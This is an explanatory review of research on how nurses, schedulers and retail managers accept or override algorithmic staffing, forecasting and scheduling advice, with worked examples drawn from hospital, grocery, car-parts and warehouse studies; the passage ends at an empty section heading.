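The experiment closest to staffing used a simulation of a Boston labour ward. On this ward, a "resource nurse", similar to a charge nurse elsewhere, assigns nurses to patients, finds beds, calls in extra staff, and delays planned inductions when the ward is too busy. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) wanted software to learn this job by watching experts, because experts find it hard to explain how they make these decisions.

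Seven resource nurses played the simulation for two and a half hours in total. This covered 60 simulated hours and produced more than 3,000 decisions. The software compared each decision with everything the nurse could have done instead. Suppose a new patient arrives when nurses A, B and C have zero, one and two patients, and the expert picks A. The software then stores four comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference in number of patients | Label |
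|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | Better |
| A minus C | −2 | Better |
| B minus A | +1 | Worse |
| C minus A | +2 | Worse |

The real comparisons also covered the type of patient, the bed and each nurse's role. From thousands of them, a decision tree (a chain of yes/no questions, and simple software even for 2018) learned to predict which of two options an expert would prefer. Write $f(i,j)=1$ if it predicts that an expert would prefer option $i$ to option $j$, and $0$ if not. The software's advice is the option that wins the most comparisons:

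$$\text{good advice} = \arg\max_i \sum_j f(i,j).$$

With the three nurses above, A wins two comparisons, B wins one and C wins none, so the software recommends A. To produce bad advice, the researchers asked for the option with the fewest wins. That option was often impossible, such as an occupied bed, so they made a second kind of bad advice by removing impossible options first. This left choices like giving the new patient to a nurse who was already busy. The simulation picked between the two kinds at random.

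Fifteen other labour nurses then played one round with good advice and one with bad, without being told which was which. They accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations (88.4%) and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones (88.2%). Their overall adherence was only 50%, which was about right because half of the advice was bad, so adherence alone is a poor measure of how well people use advice.

"Good" advice here means what the seven experts would probably have done, so the result mainly shows that two groups of nurses agree. Some of the 15 rejections of good advice were probably correct. The nurses took into account that one room on the real ward had cardiac monitoring equipment. The researchers didn't know this when they built the software, so it sometimes assigned patients with heart conditions to other rooms.

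The experiment had no round without advice and no measure of how the simulated patients fared. It shows that nurses can tell very good recommendations from very bad ones, but it doesn't show that they ran the ward better with the software than they would have without it.

### Why those figures flatter the supervisor

A sister experiment gives some idea of how the nurses did it. Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, used the same simulation and the same training data with 24 nurses and doctors. A small humanoid robot read out the advice in half of the rounds and a computer in the other half. The overall results were similar, with participants accepting 89% of good advice and rejecting 89% of bad advice. Everyone played two ten-minute rounds with one quality of advice, then two with the other. Adding up the mistakes for robot and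 computer by round gives this pattern:

| Mistake | First round with that quality | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected good advice (good rounds came first) | 15 of 97 (15%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| Rejected good advice (good rounds came second) | 16 of 106 (15%) | 7 of 100 (7%) |
| Accepted bad advice (bad rounds came first) | 14 of 99 (14%) | 9 of 112 (8%) |
| Accepted bad advice (bad rounds came second) | 16 of 100 (16%) | 8 of 107 (7%) |

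Mistakes roughly halved in the second round, rose again when the quality of the advice changed, and then halved again. Practice at the game can't explain the rise. More likely, people worked out whether the adviser was currently reliable and judged each new recommendation partly by the earlier ones. This works well when every recommendation in a round has the same quality, but it would work badly on a ward where the software is right all morning and then makes a single mistake in the afternoon.

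Gombolay and colleagues argue that people handled the change in the quality of advice better with the robot than with the computer. But in the rounds immediately after the change, people made 14 mistakes in 105 recommendations with the robot and 18 in 101 with the computer, a difference too small to be strong evidence.

Half of the advice in these experiments was bad, and a hospital would never keep software like that. If a nurse with the same 88% success rates supervised software whose advice was bad only 1% of the time, then in 1,000 recommendations she would catch about nine of the ten bad ones and reject about 115 of the 990 good ones. Her checking would be worthwhile only if accepting bad advice did at least 13 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That may well be true, because a nurse who turns down the best bed usually finds the second best, but we can't tell from the 88% figure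 alone whether her supervision helps.

When errors are rare, a nurse who expects good advice would probably reject fewer good recommendations but also catch fewer bad ones. Neither experiment tested errors that rare.

The bad advice was also easy to recognise because it was the option experts would be least likely to choose. Real software is more likely to recommend something plausible that ignores one important fact. Participants responded about two seconds after the voice finished reading the advice, and took slightly longer when the advice was bad. That is enough time to notice that a bed is occupied, but not to find out whether a nurse who looks free has just promised to cover somebody's break.

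After the experiment, the team took the robot to the real labour ward for three hours. It read the handwritten whiteboard with a camera, and three members of staff asked it ten questions, such as where to move a patient. Seven exchanges worked and three failed because of background noise. The demonstration did not measure whether the advice improved care.

### A randomised trial of operation lengths

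Hospitals rarely randomise scheduling methods, but Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, did so for the planned length of operations. As in staffing, a forecast made the day before determines who waits and who stands idle. Strömblad, Baxter-King and colleagues' *Effect of a predictive model on planned surgical duration accuracy* describes the trial, which assigned 683 colorectal and gynaecology patients to two groups between April and June 2018. For one group, a machine-learning model supplied the planned length of the operation a day ahead. For the other, the hospital used its "standard scheduling process", as described in the trial's registration, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Improving Planned Surgical Case Duration Accuracy by Leveraging the EHR*. The researchers randomised separately for each surgeon at each site, so that a fast surgeon's patients couldn't all end up in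 the same group. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management* identifies the model as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Average, in minutes | Usual scheduling | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the planned length | 59.3 | 49.5 |
| Delay to the next patient's start | 49.4 | 16.3 |
| – colorectal surgery | 70.2 | 7.8 |
| – gynaecology | 36.9 | 20.2 |
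| Time patients spent in the facility before surgery | 173.3 | 148.1 |
| Gap between operations | 70.6 | 69.1 |

The delays fell by 33 minutes although the predictions improved by only 10 minutes. This is possible because errors in the same direction add up over a day. Suppose a surgeon has three operations, each planned for two hours, and each takes 20 minutes longer. The second patient starts 20 minutes late and the third 40 minutes late, so their average delay is 30 minutes even though each estimate was only 20 minutes too short.

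In that example, adding 20 minutes to every plan would fix the problem without machine learning. Critics of the trial argued that correcting the schedulers' bias in this way would achieve the same objectives, and Strömblad and Wilson (2021) replied to them in *Simply Adjusting for Schedulers' Bias in Estimated Case Durations*. The trial compared the model with the schedulers' uncorrected estimates, so it is good evidence that the model beat usual practice, but it can't show how much of the gain required a model. A hospital testing a staffing forecast should compare it with both the manager's own estimate and that estimate adjusted for her average past error.

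*A statistical model-driven surgical case scheduling system improves multiple measures* (2019) reports a trial that compared weeks when a statistical model was used to schedule operations with weeks when another method was used. In the weeks without the model, staff scored higher on depersonalisation, a sign of burnout (3.2 against 2.0), and lower on personal accomplishment (37.5 against 40.5). The schedule also ran more efficiently with the model, and clinical outcomes were no worse.

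Neither trial tested what happens when people can change the model's number. A non-randomised study at Duke University's hospitals provides some evidence on this. Zaribafzadeh, Webster and colleagues (2023), in *Development, deployment, and implementation of a machine learning surgical case length prediction*, built a model from boosted decision trees and showed its predictions to schedulers from August 2022. Duke directed schedulers to use the predictions but let them adjust them. Over the next five months and 33,815 operations, the share of operations that schedulers predicted to within 20% of the true length was 3.4 percentage points higher than earlier that year. The share for the model's unadjusted predictions was a further 5.9 points higher.

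Assuming the schedulers' performance would otherwise have stayed the same, they achieved a little over a third of the improvement that following the model exactly would have brought. Part of the shortfall came from schedulers who were slow to adopt the model, since the gap between their estimates and its predictions shrank over the period. Another part may have come from schedulers pursuing aims other than accuracy. Before the model was introduced, they underestimated how long operations would take 2.6 times as often as they overestimated it, a pattern more likely to come from trying to fit another patient into the day than from honest guesses.

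### A prototype that shows planners its uncertainty

The most recent experiment on nurse scheduling tested how planners react to advice, not whether the advice improves a ward. Rollwagen and colleagues tried their neural-network forecasting prototype with 16 staff at a German hospital, of whom 12 were ward managers or assistant managers and four were registered nurses. The forecasts and the roster were partly artificial and showed an anonymised ward with 22 fictitious nurses.

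Each participant tried three versions of the forecast: a plain line, a line with a shaded band showing the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, and a line and band with the previous month's accuracy shown as well. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions. In the table, a score of 1 means a participant named all the right days and no wrong ones.

| | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past accuracy |
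|---|---|---|---|
| Finding days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Finding the most certain days for care demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Finding the least certain days for absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in decisions, out of 7 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Participants could read the forecast but not the band showing its uncertainty. Many looked at the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, and a short note explaining the band didn't correct this. Their confidence fell by about a point when the band appeared. This might have been reasonable if they had understood the band, because a forecast of sickness a month ahead is uncertain, but those who misread it doubted the forecast for the wrong reason. Participants' confidence also had no clear relationship with how well they did on the tasks.

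One planner asked what she was supposed to do with the uncertainty. Another suggested planning extra staff for days when absences were hard to predict. Software could turn the uncertainty into a staffing recommendation by weighing the consequences of shortages against the cost of spare nurses. The planner would then see "seven nurses" or "add one reserve" instead of a shaded area.

The second half of the session tested the effect of explanations. Participants saw six suggested roster changes without explanations and six with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". They accepted 4.5 on average with explanations and 4.4 without, and their confidence was the same. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of half a suggestion either way. It also can't show whether accepting four or five out of six was sensible, because the suggestions had no known right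 answer.

Participants liked the explanations, and several said that they trusted the advice more because of them. But eye-tracking glasses showed that the share of viewing time spent on the roster fell from 73% to 65%, while the share spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations replaced checking instead of helping with it. Participants may simply have had more text to read, but either way they spent a smaller share of their time looking at the roster, where a mistake would be visible.

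### Why people misuse advice

Laboratory experiments outside hospitals help explain why people override advice unnecessarily and why they fail to override it when they should. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, in a paper on experiments with simple statistical models. People forgave a person's mistakes more easily than a model's, and after watching a model make forecasts, they became less willing to bet on it than on a person, even when they had seen the model do better.

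*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Being able to adjust them also led to better forecasts, because people stayed closer to the model. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control but didn't need much.

For a ward, this suggests letting the manager change the recommended staffing level by one nurse in either direction. She might then follow the software on ordinary days instead of ignoring it. But a limit of one nurse would stop her from correcting a forecast that is off by three nurses because of a bed closure, and the experiments didn't include surprises like that. To get both benefits, a hospital could allow small changes freely and ask for a specific reason before a large one.

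Letting people adjust an algorithm's advice helps only if they know when to adjust it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Maya Balakrishnan, Kris Ferreira and Jordan Tong studied people who forecast product demand with an algorithm's help and sometimes had information the algorithm lacked. The best strategy was to follow the algorithm when they had no extra information and depart from it sharply when they had some. Many instead took roughly the same weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's every time, which raised their errors by 20–61%.

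Suppose a manager always moves 30% of the way from the software's number to her own. If the software recommends eight nurses and she knows that a closure has cut the need to five, she settles on 7.1. If it recommends eight and she merely has a feeling that it should be eleven, she settles on 8.9. She changes the plan by 0.9 nurses both times, although only the first change is based on a fact. A fixed weight can still beat using either number alone, as the formula for combining two estimates shows, but it makes too little use of her knowledge on the days when she knows most.

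Telling people which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, reduced the errors by 25%. Training people to start from the algorithm's number and change it only to account for their private information reduced them by 34%. The German prototype's explanations gave the software's reason for a change but not the facts it lacked, so a planner still could not tell whether the forecast already included a fact she knew. A line such as "includes sick calls up to 6 a.m.; does not include bed closures" would be shorter and perhaps more useful.

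Workload also affects reliance. Clare Snyder, Samantha Keppler and Stephen Leider ran a laboratory experiment in which people served simulated customers with an algorithm's help. People sensibly relied on the advice more when the algorithm was better, but they also relied on it more when customers arrived faster. The experiment did not study wards, but it suggests that managers may check software's advice least during a sudden rush of patients, when its data are most likely to be out of date.

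*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments in which people received equally accurate forecasts labelled as coming from either an AI or a traditional model. After errors, people made larger adjustments to the forecasts labelled as AI. The researchers think that people expect more of AI and are therefore more disappointed when it fails. They also studied about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was replacing its traditional system with an AI one. There, the software changed along with its name, so the experiments are better evidence about the label's effect. The retailer's users made smaller adjustments as the software improved, which suggests that they noticed the improvement.

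Whether a strong reaction to an error does any harm depends on the kind of error. Suppose a forecast is too high by a steady amount $b$ and also has a random error of typical size $a$, unrelated from one day to the next. If the manager subtracts a fraction $k$ of yesterday's error from today's forecast, the average squared error becomes

$$(1-k)^2b^2 + (1+k^2)a^2.$$

Her correction shrinks the first term by removing part of the steady bias, but it increases the second by adding some of yesterday's random error to today's. If she corrects for half of yesterday's error, the forecast improves only when the steady bias is more than about 58% of the random error. If there is no steady bias, the same correction raises the typical error by 12%, and correcting for all of yesterday's error raises it by 41%. A manager who reacts more strongly because the forecast is labelled "AI" has a larger $k$,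 so her correction helps only if the bias is larger too. Averaging the errors from a month of shifts before making a correction would avoid most of the added random error.

### People and AI across 106 experiments

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined results like these in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23, so it showed no complementarity.

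The average doesn't show that the benefit of combining people with AI depended on which was better alone, which matters for staffing. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that doing a task well and judging somebody else's attempt take the same skill, so a manager who forecasts poorly will often pick the wrong moments to overrule a good forecast. The labour-ward figures follow the same pattern, in that nurses who greatly improve the results of an adviser that is wrong half the time could worsen the results of one that is rarely wrong.

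Combinations of people and automated systems also performed worse on decisions, where people chose between given options, and better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text. Approving a recommended redeployment is a decision. Drafting a roster from rules, requests and partly remembered promises involves both choosing and creating, but few of the experiments resembled it.

The result is less discouraging for hospitals than it sounds. The comparison with "the better of the two" requires knowing which is better, and a hospital may not know that when it chooses a system. If managers beat the software on one ward and lose to it on another, and nobody has measured which is which, a combination that beats managers alone is already useful. The average also describes how well people combined their judgement with the AI's, not how well they could have. The experiments on private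 information show that the same people can make smaller errors once they know what the software leaves out.

The AI in these experiments predates the systems of 2026, so the numbers have probably changed, though the pattern may not have. Better AI outperforms people working alone more often, and adding a person tended to make results worse in those cases. However, a current system can answer questions, request information from the manager and revise its recommendation. In most of the older experiments, people received fixed advice that they could only accept or reject.

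### How close the laboratory comes to a charge nurse's day

The labour-ward simulation had real nurses, a realistic mix of patients and a steady stream of decisions, so it was far closer to the job than experiments in which people forecast students' exam scores. But each ten-minute round represented an hour on the ward, and nurses received about nine recommendations per round, one at a time, each with a button to accept or reject it. On a real ward, a charge nurse deals with a staffing gap between a phone call from the emergency department and a relative who wants to see the doctor. She may not look at the recommendation for half an hour, and by then the nurse she was advised to move may be busy.

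In laboratory experiments, participants see all the relevant information on a screen, apart from any private information the researchers choose to hand out. A ward manager has to gather it herself. She walks past a bed and notices that the patient is confused, or talks to a colleague and finds that she is close to tears. An experiment that supplies all the facts may underrate a good manager because it leaves out most of what she contributes. It may also overrate her because it ignores the time she would need to collect those facts.

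Laboratory tasks usually have a right answer, which people often see soon after they decide. A charge nurse who rejects advice to send a nurse to another ward never learns what would have happened had she agreed. If her ward then has a quiet afternoon, she may conclude that she was lucky, or that she was right to keep the nurse, while other staff deal with the shortage she caused. She therefore gets less practice at telling good advice from bad than the participants in Boston got in twenty minutes.

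Decisions on a ward also affect later ones. In the simulation, assigning a patient to the wrong nurse had no effect after the round ended. A real nurse remembers that she has moved wards three times this week, and the manager who accepted all three recommendations will need to ask her for a favour on Friday. Someone who judged each recommendation separately, as is done in experiments, might find nothing wrong with any of them.

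## What happened when store and warehouse managers overrode algorithms

Most of the measured evidence on overrides comes from shops and warehouses, because retailers keep much better records of them than hospitals do. Retail software typically logs what it recommended and what the manager changed, and the tills record what customers bought afterwards. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of overrides with their results, and some companies have let them run experiments in which managers could override only some decisions. When a nurse manager turns down a redeployment over the phone, the decision isn't logged in this way, and nothing on a ward records the results as a till records sales. The software in the shop and warehouse studies mostly forecasts demand or optimises stock and schedules, and nearly all of it predates the AI agents of 2026.

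### Changing rosters at a grocery chain

The closest parallel to nurse rostering comes from a large grocery retailer whose software forecasts how busy each store will be and schedules staff to match, while store managers can override it. Caleb Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo analysed five years of the company's administrative records from more than 500 stores in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, a working paper that Harvard Business School lists in versions from December 2022 and April 2024. The paper is also the first chapter of Kwon's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, which describes it as a study of how managers can increase a store's labour productivity by overriding the software.

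That conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict Meehl's comparisons, in which people rarely beat a formula. The store managers started with the software's schedule and changed the parts they disagreed with, rather than writing their own from scratch, so they could keep most of what it got right. The conclusion doesn't mean that the average override helps, or that managers would do even better with more freedom.

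The 2022 version of the paper examined how overrides of a "commercial algorithm" affect store performance, and the 2024 version examined whether head office should let managers override an "AI-driven" tool. Hospitals face the second question, and an average effect can't fully answer it, because overrides could help on average while some managers' overrides hurt performance. The change from "algorithm" to "AI" matters less, because both versions describe a tool that forecasts demand and schedules labour, not a language model or an agent that negotiates with staff.

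Labour productivity in a shop usually means sales divided by hours worked, and adding hours affects this measure very differently from removing them. The table shows an invented store that keeps 30% of its sales as gross profit and pays $18 an hour.

| Manager's change | Hours | Sales | Sales per hour | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $20,000 | $100 | – |
| Removes 10 hours, loses $800 of sales | 190 | $19,200 | $101 | −$60 |
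| Adds 10 hours, gains $800 of sales | 210 | $20,800 | $99 | +$60 |

Removing hours makes the store more productive and less profitable, and adding them does the reverse. If $S$ is current sales, $H$ is current hours and $s$ is what one more hour would bring in, that hour raises productivity only if

$$s > \frac{S}{H},$$

which here means more than $100. It raises profit if the gross profit on the extra sales exceeds the wage, which happens at $60. An hour that brings in $80 is therefore worth paying for even though it lowers productivity. Productivity on a ward has the same flaw when a hospital measures it as patients per nurse, because the figure "improves" every time a manager sends a nurse home.

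The size of an override matters as well as its direction. Suppose the software's schedule is wrong by $e$ hours and the manager moves it by $d$ hours in the right direction. The squared error falls by

$$e^2-(e-d)^2 = d(2e-d),$$

which is positive only when $d$ is less than twice $e$. If the software schedules ten hours too few, adding 15 leaves the store closer to what it needs, but adding 25 leaves it further away than before, although the manager was right that it needed more staff. A study that averages all overrides together can't separate managers who misjudge the direction from managers who overdo a good idea, and these two groups need different help.

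Managers also choose when to override, which makes the effects of their overrides hard to measure. Suppose a manager knows about a football match near the store and adds 20 staff hours to the usual 200. Sales rise from $20,000 to $24,000 because of the match, so sales per staff hour rise from $100 to $109. Compared with ordinary days, her change appears to have produced a 9% gain. But if the fans would have spent the same amount without the extra staff, sales per staff hour would have been $120 without her change. Conversely, if managers mostly rewrite the schedule after three people have called in sick, overrides will appear to cause bad days.

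Comparing each store with itself on the same weekday removes lasting differences between stores, but one-off events such as a football match can still distort the comparison. To address this, a researcher can look for something that makes managers override more often but has no other effect on sales, or persuade the company to allow overrides at random. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo used administrative records, so their result depends on how well statistical adjustment accounts for managers' reasons for overriding. The records did let them study real managers making thousands of ordinary decisions over five years, which a laboratory experiment could not do.

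Managers may raise productivity in ways unrelated to forecasting. The third chapter of Kwon's thesis, written with Raman, studies how inconsistent work schedules can increase lateness and absence. Kwon and Raman argue that such schedules may match staff to demand more closely but harm employees' well-being and performance. Suppose software changes the start times of 100 eight-hour shifts and saves ten hours of idle time. If the new times raise the absence rate from 3% to 4.5%, the store loses 12 hours, two more than it saved. A manager who overrides the software to give employees the same shifts every week could avoid that loss without knowing anything about customer demand.

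However, the second chapter suggests that flexible schedules may do much to raise store productivity. The two chapters' findings are compatible, because a store can need flexibility in total hours while each employee works better with a steady pattern. It is therefore risky to optimise for flexibility or steady patterns alone.

Some overrides probably correct bad data. Kwon, Antonio Moreno and Raman followed the grocery study with a January 2025 working paper on how inaccurate inputs affect algorithmic labour scheduling, listed on Harvard Business School's *Ananth Raman* page. If a store's software still lists a student as free on Wednesday mornings after her timetable has changed, her manager will have to override the schedule every week. Correcting her availability once would be better than trusting the schedule or crediting the manager's judgement.

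### Overriding the order or the forecast

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested overrides in an experiment at a car-parts retailer, which the grocery study could not do. Merchants, the staff responsible for the product range, could override a data-driven decision tool, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The tool predates current AI. With a modern system, the reduction might be larger if the system forecasts better, or smaller if merchants override it less.

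Overrides increased profitability for parts in their growth stage but reduced it for parts that were mature or in decline, and the average combines the two effects. A part for a recent car model has a short sales history, so a merchant who follows the car market may notice demand before it appears in the sales data. A part for a 15-year-old car has a long sales history, which leaves the merchant less to add. Banning all overrides would have lost the retailer the gains on growth-stage parts, but allowing them for every part would have lost it more.

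Hospital software may likewise have ten years of records for an established medical ward and three weeks for a newly opened unit. The car-parts result suggests that managers' overrides are more likely to help on the new unit. It does not favour experienced managers in general, since an experienced manager may spend most of her time on the established ward, where the software also has the most data.

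*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports the opposite result from another large field experiment at a spare-parts chain. This time, merchants could change the demand forecast that went into the inventory algorithm. Their adjustments increased profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving the whole process to the software.

One possible reason is that changing the forecast leaves the rest of the calculation intact. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 units, adds 20 as a safety margin and recommends stocking 120. A merchant expects to sell 110. If she sees only the 120, she may think it too high and cut it to 110. If she can change the forecast instead, she raises it from 100 to 110, and the software adds the same margin and recommends 130.

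This could easily happen in staffing. Software might expect a shift to need six nurses and recommend seven because a shortage is worse than a spare nurse. A manager who expects to need seven will approve that number. If she had been able to enter her own estimate, the software would have raised its forecast and probably recommended eight. An adjustment such as "four more admissions than forecast" is also easier to check afterwards than "one more nurse".

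The two experiments involved different decisions and different software, so they can't prove that changing inputs is better than changing outputs. A retailer would need to compare both kinds of override in the same experiment to be sure. Even so, the experiments' contrasting results make it hard to defend any general claim that overrides help or hurt.

The forecast experiment also measured accuracy and profit separately, and found that improving one does not necessarily improve the other. In a hypothetical example, the software orders the right number of wiper blades but two brake pads too few, losing $30 of profit on each. A merchant corrects the brake pads but orders five wiper blades too many, at a cost of 50 cents each. The total error rises from two units to five while its cost falls from $60 to $2.50, so a company that judged her on forecast accuracy would discourage a change that saved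 it money.

Most staffing studies have the same weakness because they measure errors in nurses or hours. A forecast that is slightly wrong on 20 quiet nights may do less damage than one that is perfect on those nights but misses the night when two patients deteriorate. In the experiment, the effect of merchants' adjustments on profit varied with a product's margin, its stage of life and the size of its supplier. A hospital could look for similar differences between day and night shifts, or between wards with different patients, before judging its managers by a single average.

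### When managers knew more than the model

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a study at a large retailer. The study found that managers can improve forecasts by selectively overriding a model when historical data are limited or conditions are uncertain, but that their discretion can do harm when stakeholders pressure them or when their incentives conflict with the company's. Both findings fit the car-parts experiment, though neither shows how often managers will override the model at the right times.

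In research on parts stocking, managers were somewhat better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports that managers improved stocking decisions for parts with volatile demand because they anticipated changes in the chance of a sale better than the model did, even without an explicit indicator of the model's performance. But they overrode recommendations for these parts only slightly more often than for stable ones. The odds of an override were 5.71% higher, so if managers overrode 20% of recommendations for stable parts, they would override about 21% for volatile ones.

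How far ahead a forecast is made could matter as much as uncertainty. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) examined both in a retail field experiment on demand forecasting with machine learning. It distinguishes between automation, where the software forecasts alone, adjustable automation, where people can change its forecast, and augmentation, where people take a larger part in the prediction. The distinction is useful for staffing because a manager knows different things at different times. Six weeks ahead she may know about a planned ward closure, and two hours ahead she may know that a patient's family has asked to take him home. A test of same-day overrides can't show whether she should also change the roster six weeks ahead.

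People don't always make better decisions than algorithms in uncertain conditions. When demand changes quickly, managers usually have more decisions to make and less time for each. The business school IESE summarises research at Zara, where software recommended clearance prices. Most managers were more likely to override the software when they had too many recommendations to check, so their overrides were partly a response to overload and not just an exercise of expert judgement.

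Zara changed its dashboards to show managers the revenue they had achieved and to make that feedback easier to interpret. Managers then followed the tool's recommendations more often, especially those who had overridden it most. They had been paying more attention to the unsold stock they could see in the shop than to revenue, which was not visible there. Similarly, staffing software that showed a ward manager a neighbouring ward's shortage alongside her own might reduce unhelpful refusals without restricting her.

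Tobias Huelden, Vitalijs Jascisens, Lars Roemheld and Tobias Werner ran two field experiments with around 700,000 products at Zalando, the European online fashion retailer. They found that some human changes to algorithmic prices improved commercial results while others made them worse. They could also predict which changes were likely to be good, which makes it possible to block only the rest. Pricing is far from nursing, but the finding suggests that the mixed results for car parts were not peculiar to one retailer or one team of merchants.

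### Designing the algorithm around the override

Companies can also use overrides to improve the recommendation. Jiankun Sun, Dennis Zhang, Haoyuan Hu and Jan Van Mieghem did so at warehouses of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, where packing workers received instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and how to arrange the items. Workers did not follow the instructions for 5.8% of packages, often fetching a bigger box instead, which took extra time.

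Workers overrode the algorithm's packing instructions for two kinds of reason. Some had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. Others found the instructions too complicated to carry out, or didn't want to follow them. A box can be large enough on paper and still require an arrangement that nobody can manage in a few seconds. The second group's overrides showed that the algorithm didn't account for the person doing the packing, not that it had made an error in its geometry.

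In a study published in 2022, researchers used machine learning to predict which packages a worker would move to a bigger box. They then changed a conventional optimisation algorithm so that it recommended a bigger box for those packages from the start, and assigned orders at random to the old algorithm or the new one. Workers moved 23.8% of the targeted packages to a larger box under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time for these packages was 4.5% lower.

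The reasoning is simple enough to reproduce. Suppose a bigger box costs 4 cents more and a worker who has to switch boxes loses time worth 10 cents. If the chance of a switch is $p$, recommending the small box has an expected extra cost of $14p$ cents, while recommending the big one always costs 4 cents. The big box is the better recommendation when

$$p > \frac{4}{14} \approx 0.29.$$

The smaller box is better if the worker will use it, but if the worker probably won't, the software can get a better result by recommending a larger one.

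This problem can also arise in redeployment. Suppose the best match for a short-staffed ward is a nurse whose manager refuses to release her 60% of the time, and each refusal leaves the ward waiting another 20 minutes. Software that doesn't account for these refusals will keep recommending her, even though suggesting the second-best match might fill the gap sooner.

Anticipating refusals could be unfair to nurses, though, which isn't a concern with boxes. If the software learned that a nurse's manager always says yes, it would send that nurse away more often, and she may mind very much. Managers who refused most would keep most of their staff. Allen and colleagues found something similar without an algorithm, when managers kept taking nurses from two well-run wards and some of those nurses began to leave. A hospital that copies the Alibaba approach should therefore have the software learn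 from refusals based on facts, such as a missing skill, and not from a manager's general reluctance to share.

### Stable schedules as a missing goal

A scheduling program matches staff to demand because its designers set that goal. If steady working hours also make people more productive, a program that isn't designed to provide them will create schedules that look efficient but perform badly. An experiment that began in 2015 at the clothing retailer Gap tested this idea, using working practices rather than software.

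*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in 28 Gap stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas. The researchers randomly assigned 19 stores to new scheduling practices and used the other nine for comparison. The practices included more consistent shift times from week to week, more dependable hours for a core group of employees and an app for swapping shifts. All 28 stores were already publishing schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts, so the experiment measured the effect of adding the new practices to those changes.

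Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues reported in *Management Science* in 2022 that labour productivity rose by 5.1% in the stores with the new practices. Sales rose by 3.3% while hours worked fell by 1.8%, so the gain didn't come from cutting hours at the expense of sales, the problem in the grocery example above. With only 28 stores, a few unusually good or bad managers could have affected the size of the result, and the experiment can't show which of the practices mattered most.

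Managers in the Gap study offered a plausible explanation. One said that an employee who works every Tuesday knows about the regular Tuesday promotion and puts up the right signs without being told. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* calls this specialisation and adds that the labour-cost savings didn't come from cutting employees' scheduled hours. A nurse who regularly works the same days on the same ward may similarly know which consultant does the Wednesday round and where the spare pumps are. A program that treats nurses with the same qualification as interchangeable would not account for this knowledge.

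Keeping schedules steady has drawbacks when demand changes. Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws* describes research by Masoud Kamalahmadi, Qiuping Yu and Yong-Pin Zhou on just-in-time scheduling, which helps service companies reduce labour costs but can affect how well employees work. In their data from a restaurant chain, calling in servers at a few days' notice had no clear effect on productivity, but changing their hours on the same day reduced sales per bill by about 4%, apparently because servers put less effort into selling extras. This supports distinguishing between these two kinds of late change, which hospitals often count together. Asking a nurse on Monday to work on Friday may be much less harmful than asking her at 6 p.m. to stay until midnight.

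Nurses don't do sales work, and professional duty may keep their effort from falling. The harm might instead appear in other ways, such as tiredness, sickness or resignations. There is still little research on schedule consistency even in retail, according to *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity* (2024). A 2025 working paper by Bruno Apaolaza, Santiago Gallino and Kwon, cited in *OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, uses data on 280 million shifts at 20 retailers to study what makes scheduling "responsible". With that much data, researchers can separate the effects of features that the Gap experiment had to test together, such as notice, regular start times and the number of hours, although managers didn't assign those features at random.

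Decisions made above the store manager's level also disrupt schedules. At Gap, late changes to shipments, unexpected sales and visits from head office all upset schedules that managers had planned in advance. Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* quotes a Gap manager who had four days' notice of a visit and had to add staff. Another manager entered "new hire" in the schedule, hoping to hire someone before that week arrived.

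A scheduling system's log would record each of these changes as an override by the store manager, even though neither her knowledge nor her attitude to algorithms caused it. Hospitals also make late decisions of this kind, such as opening extra beds on a Friday afternoon. Before a hospital tries to reduce its managers' overrides, it should find out how many result from someone else's late decision.

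### Amazon's plan to enforce staffing recommendations

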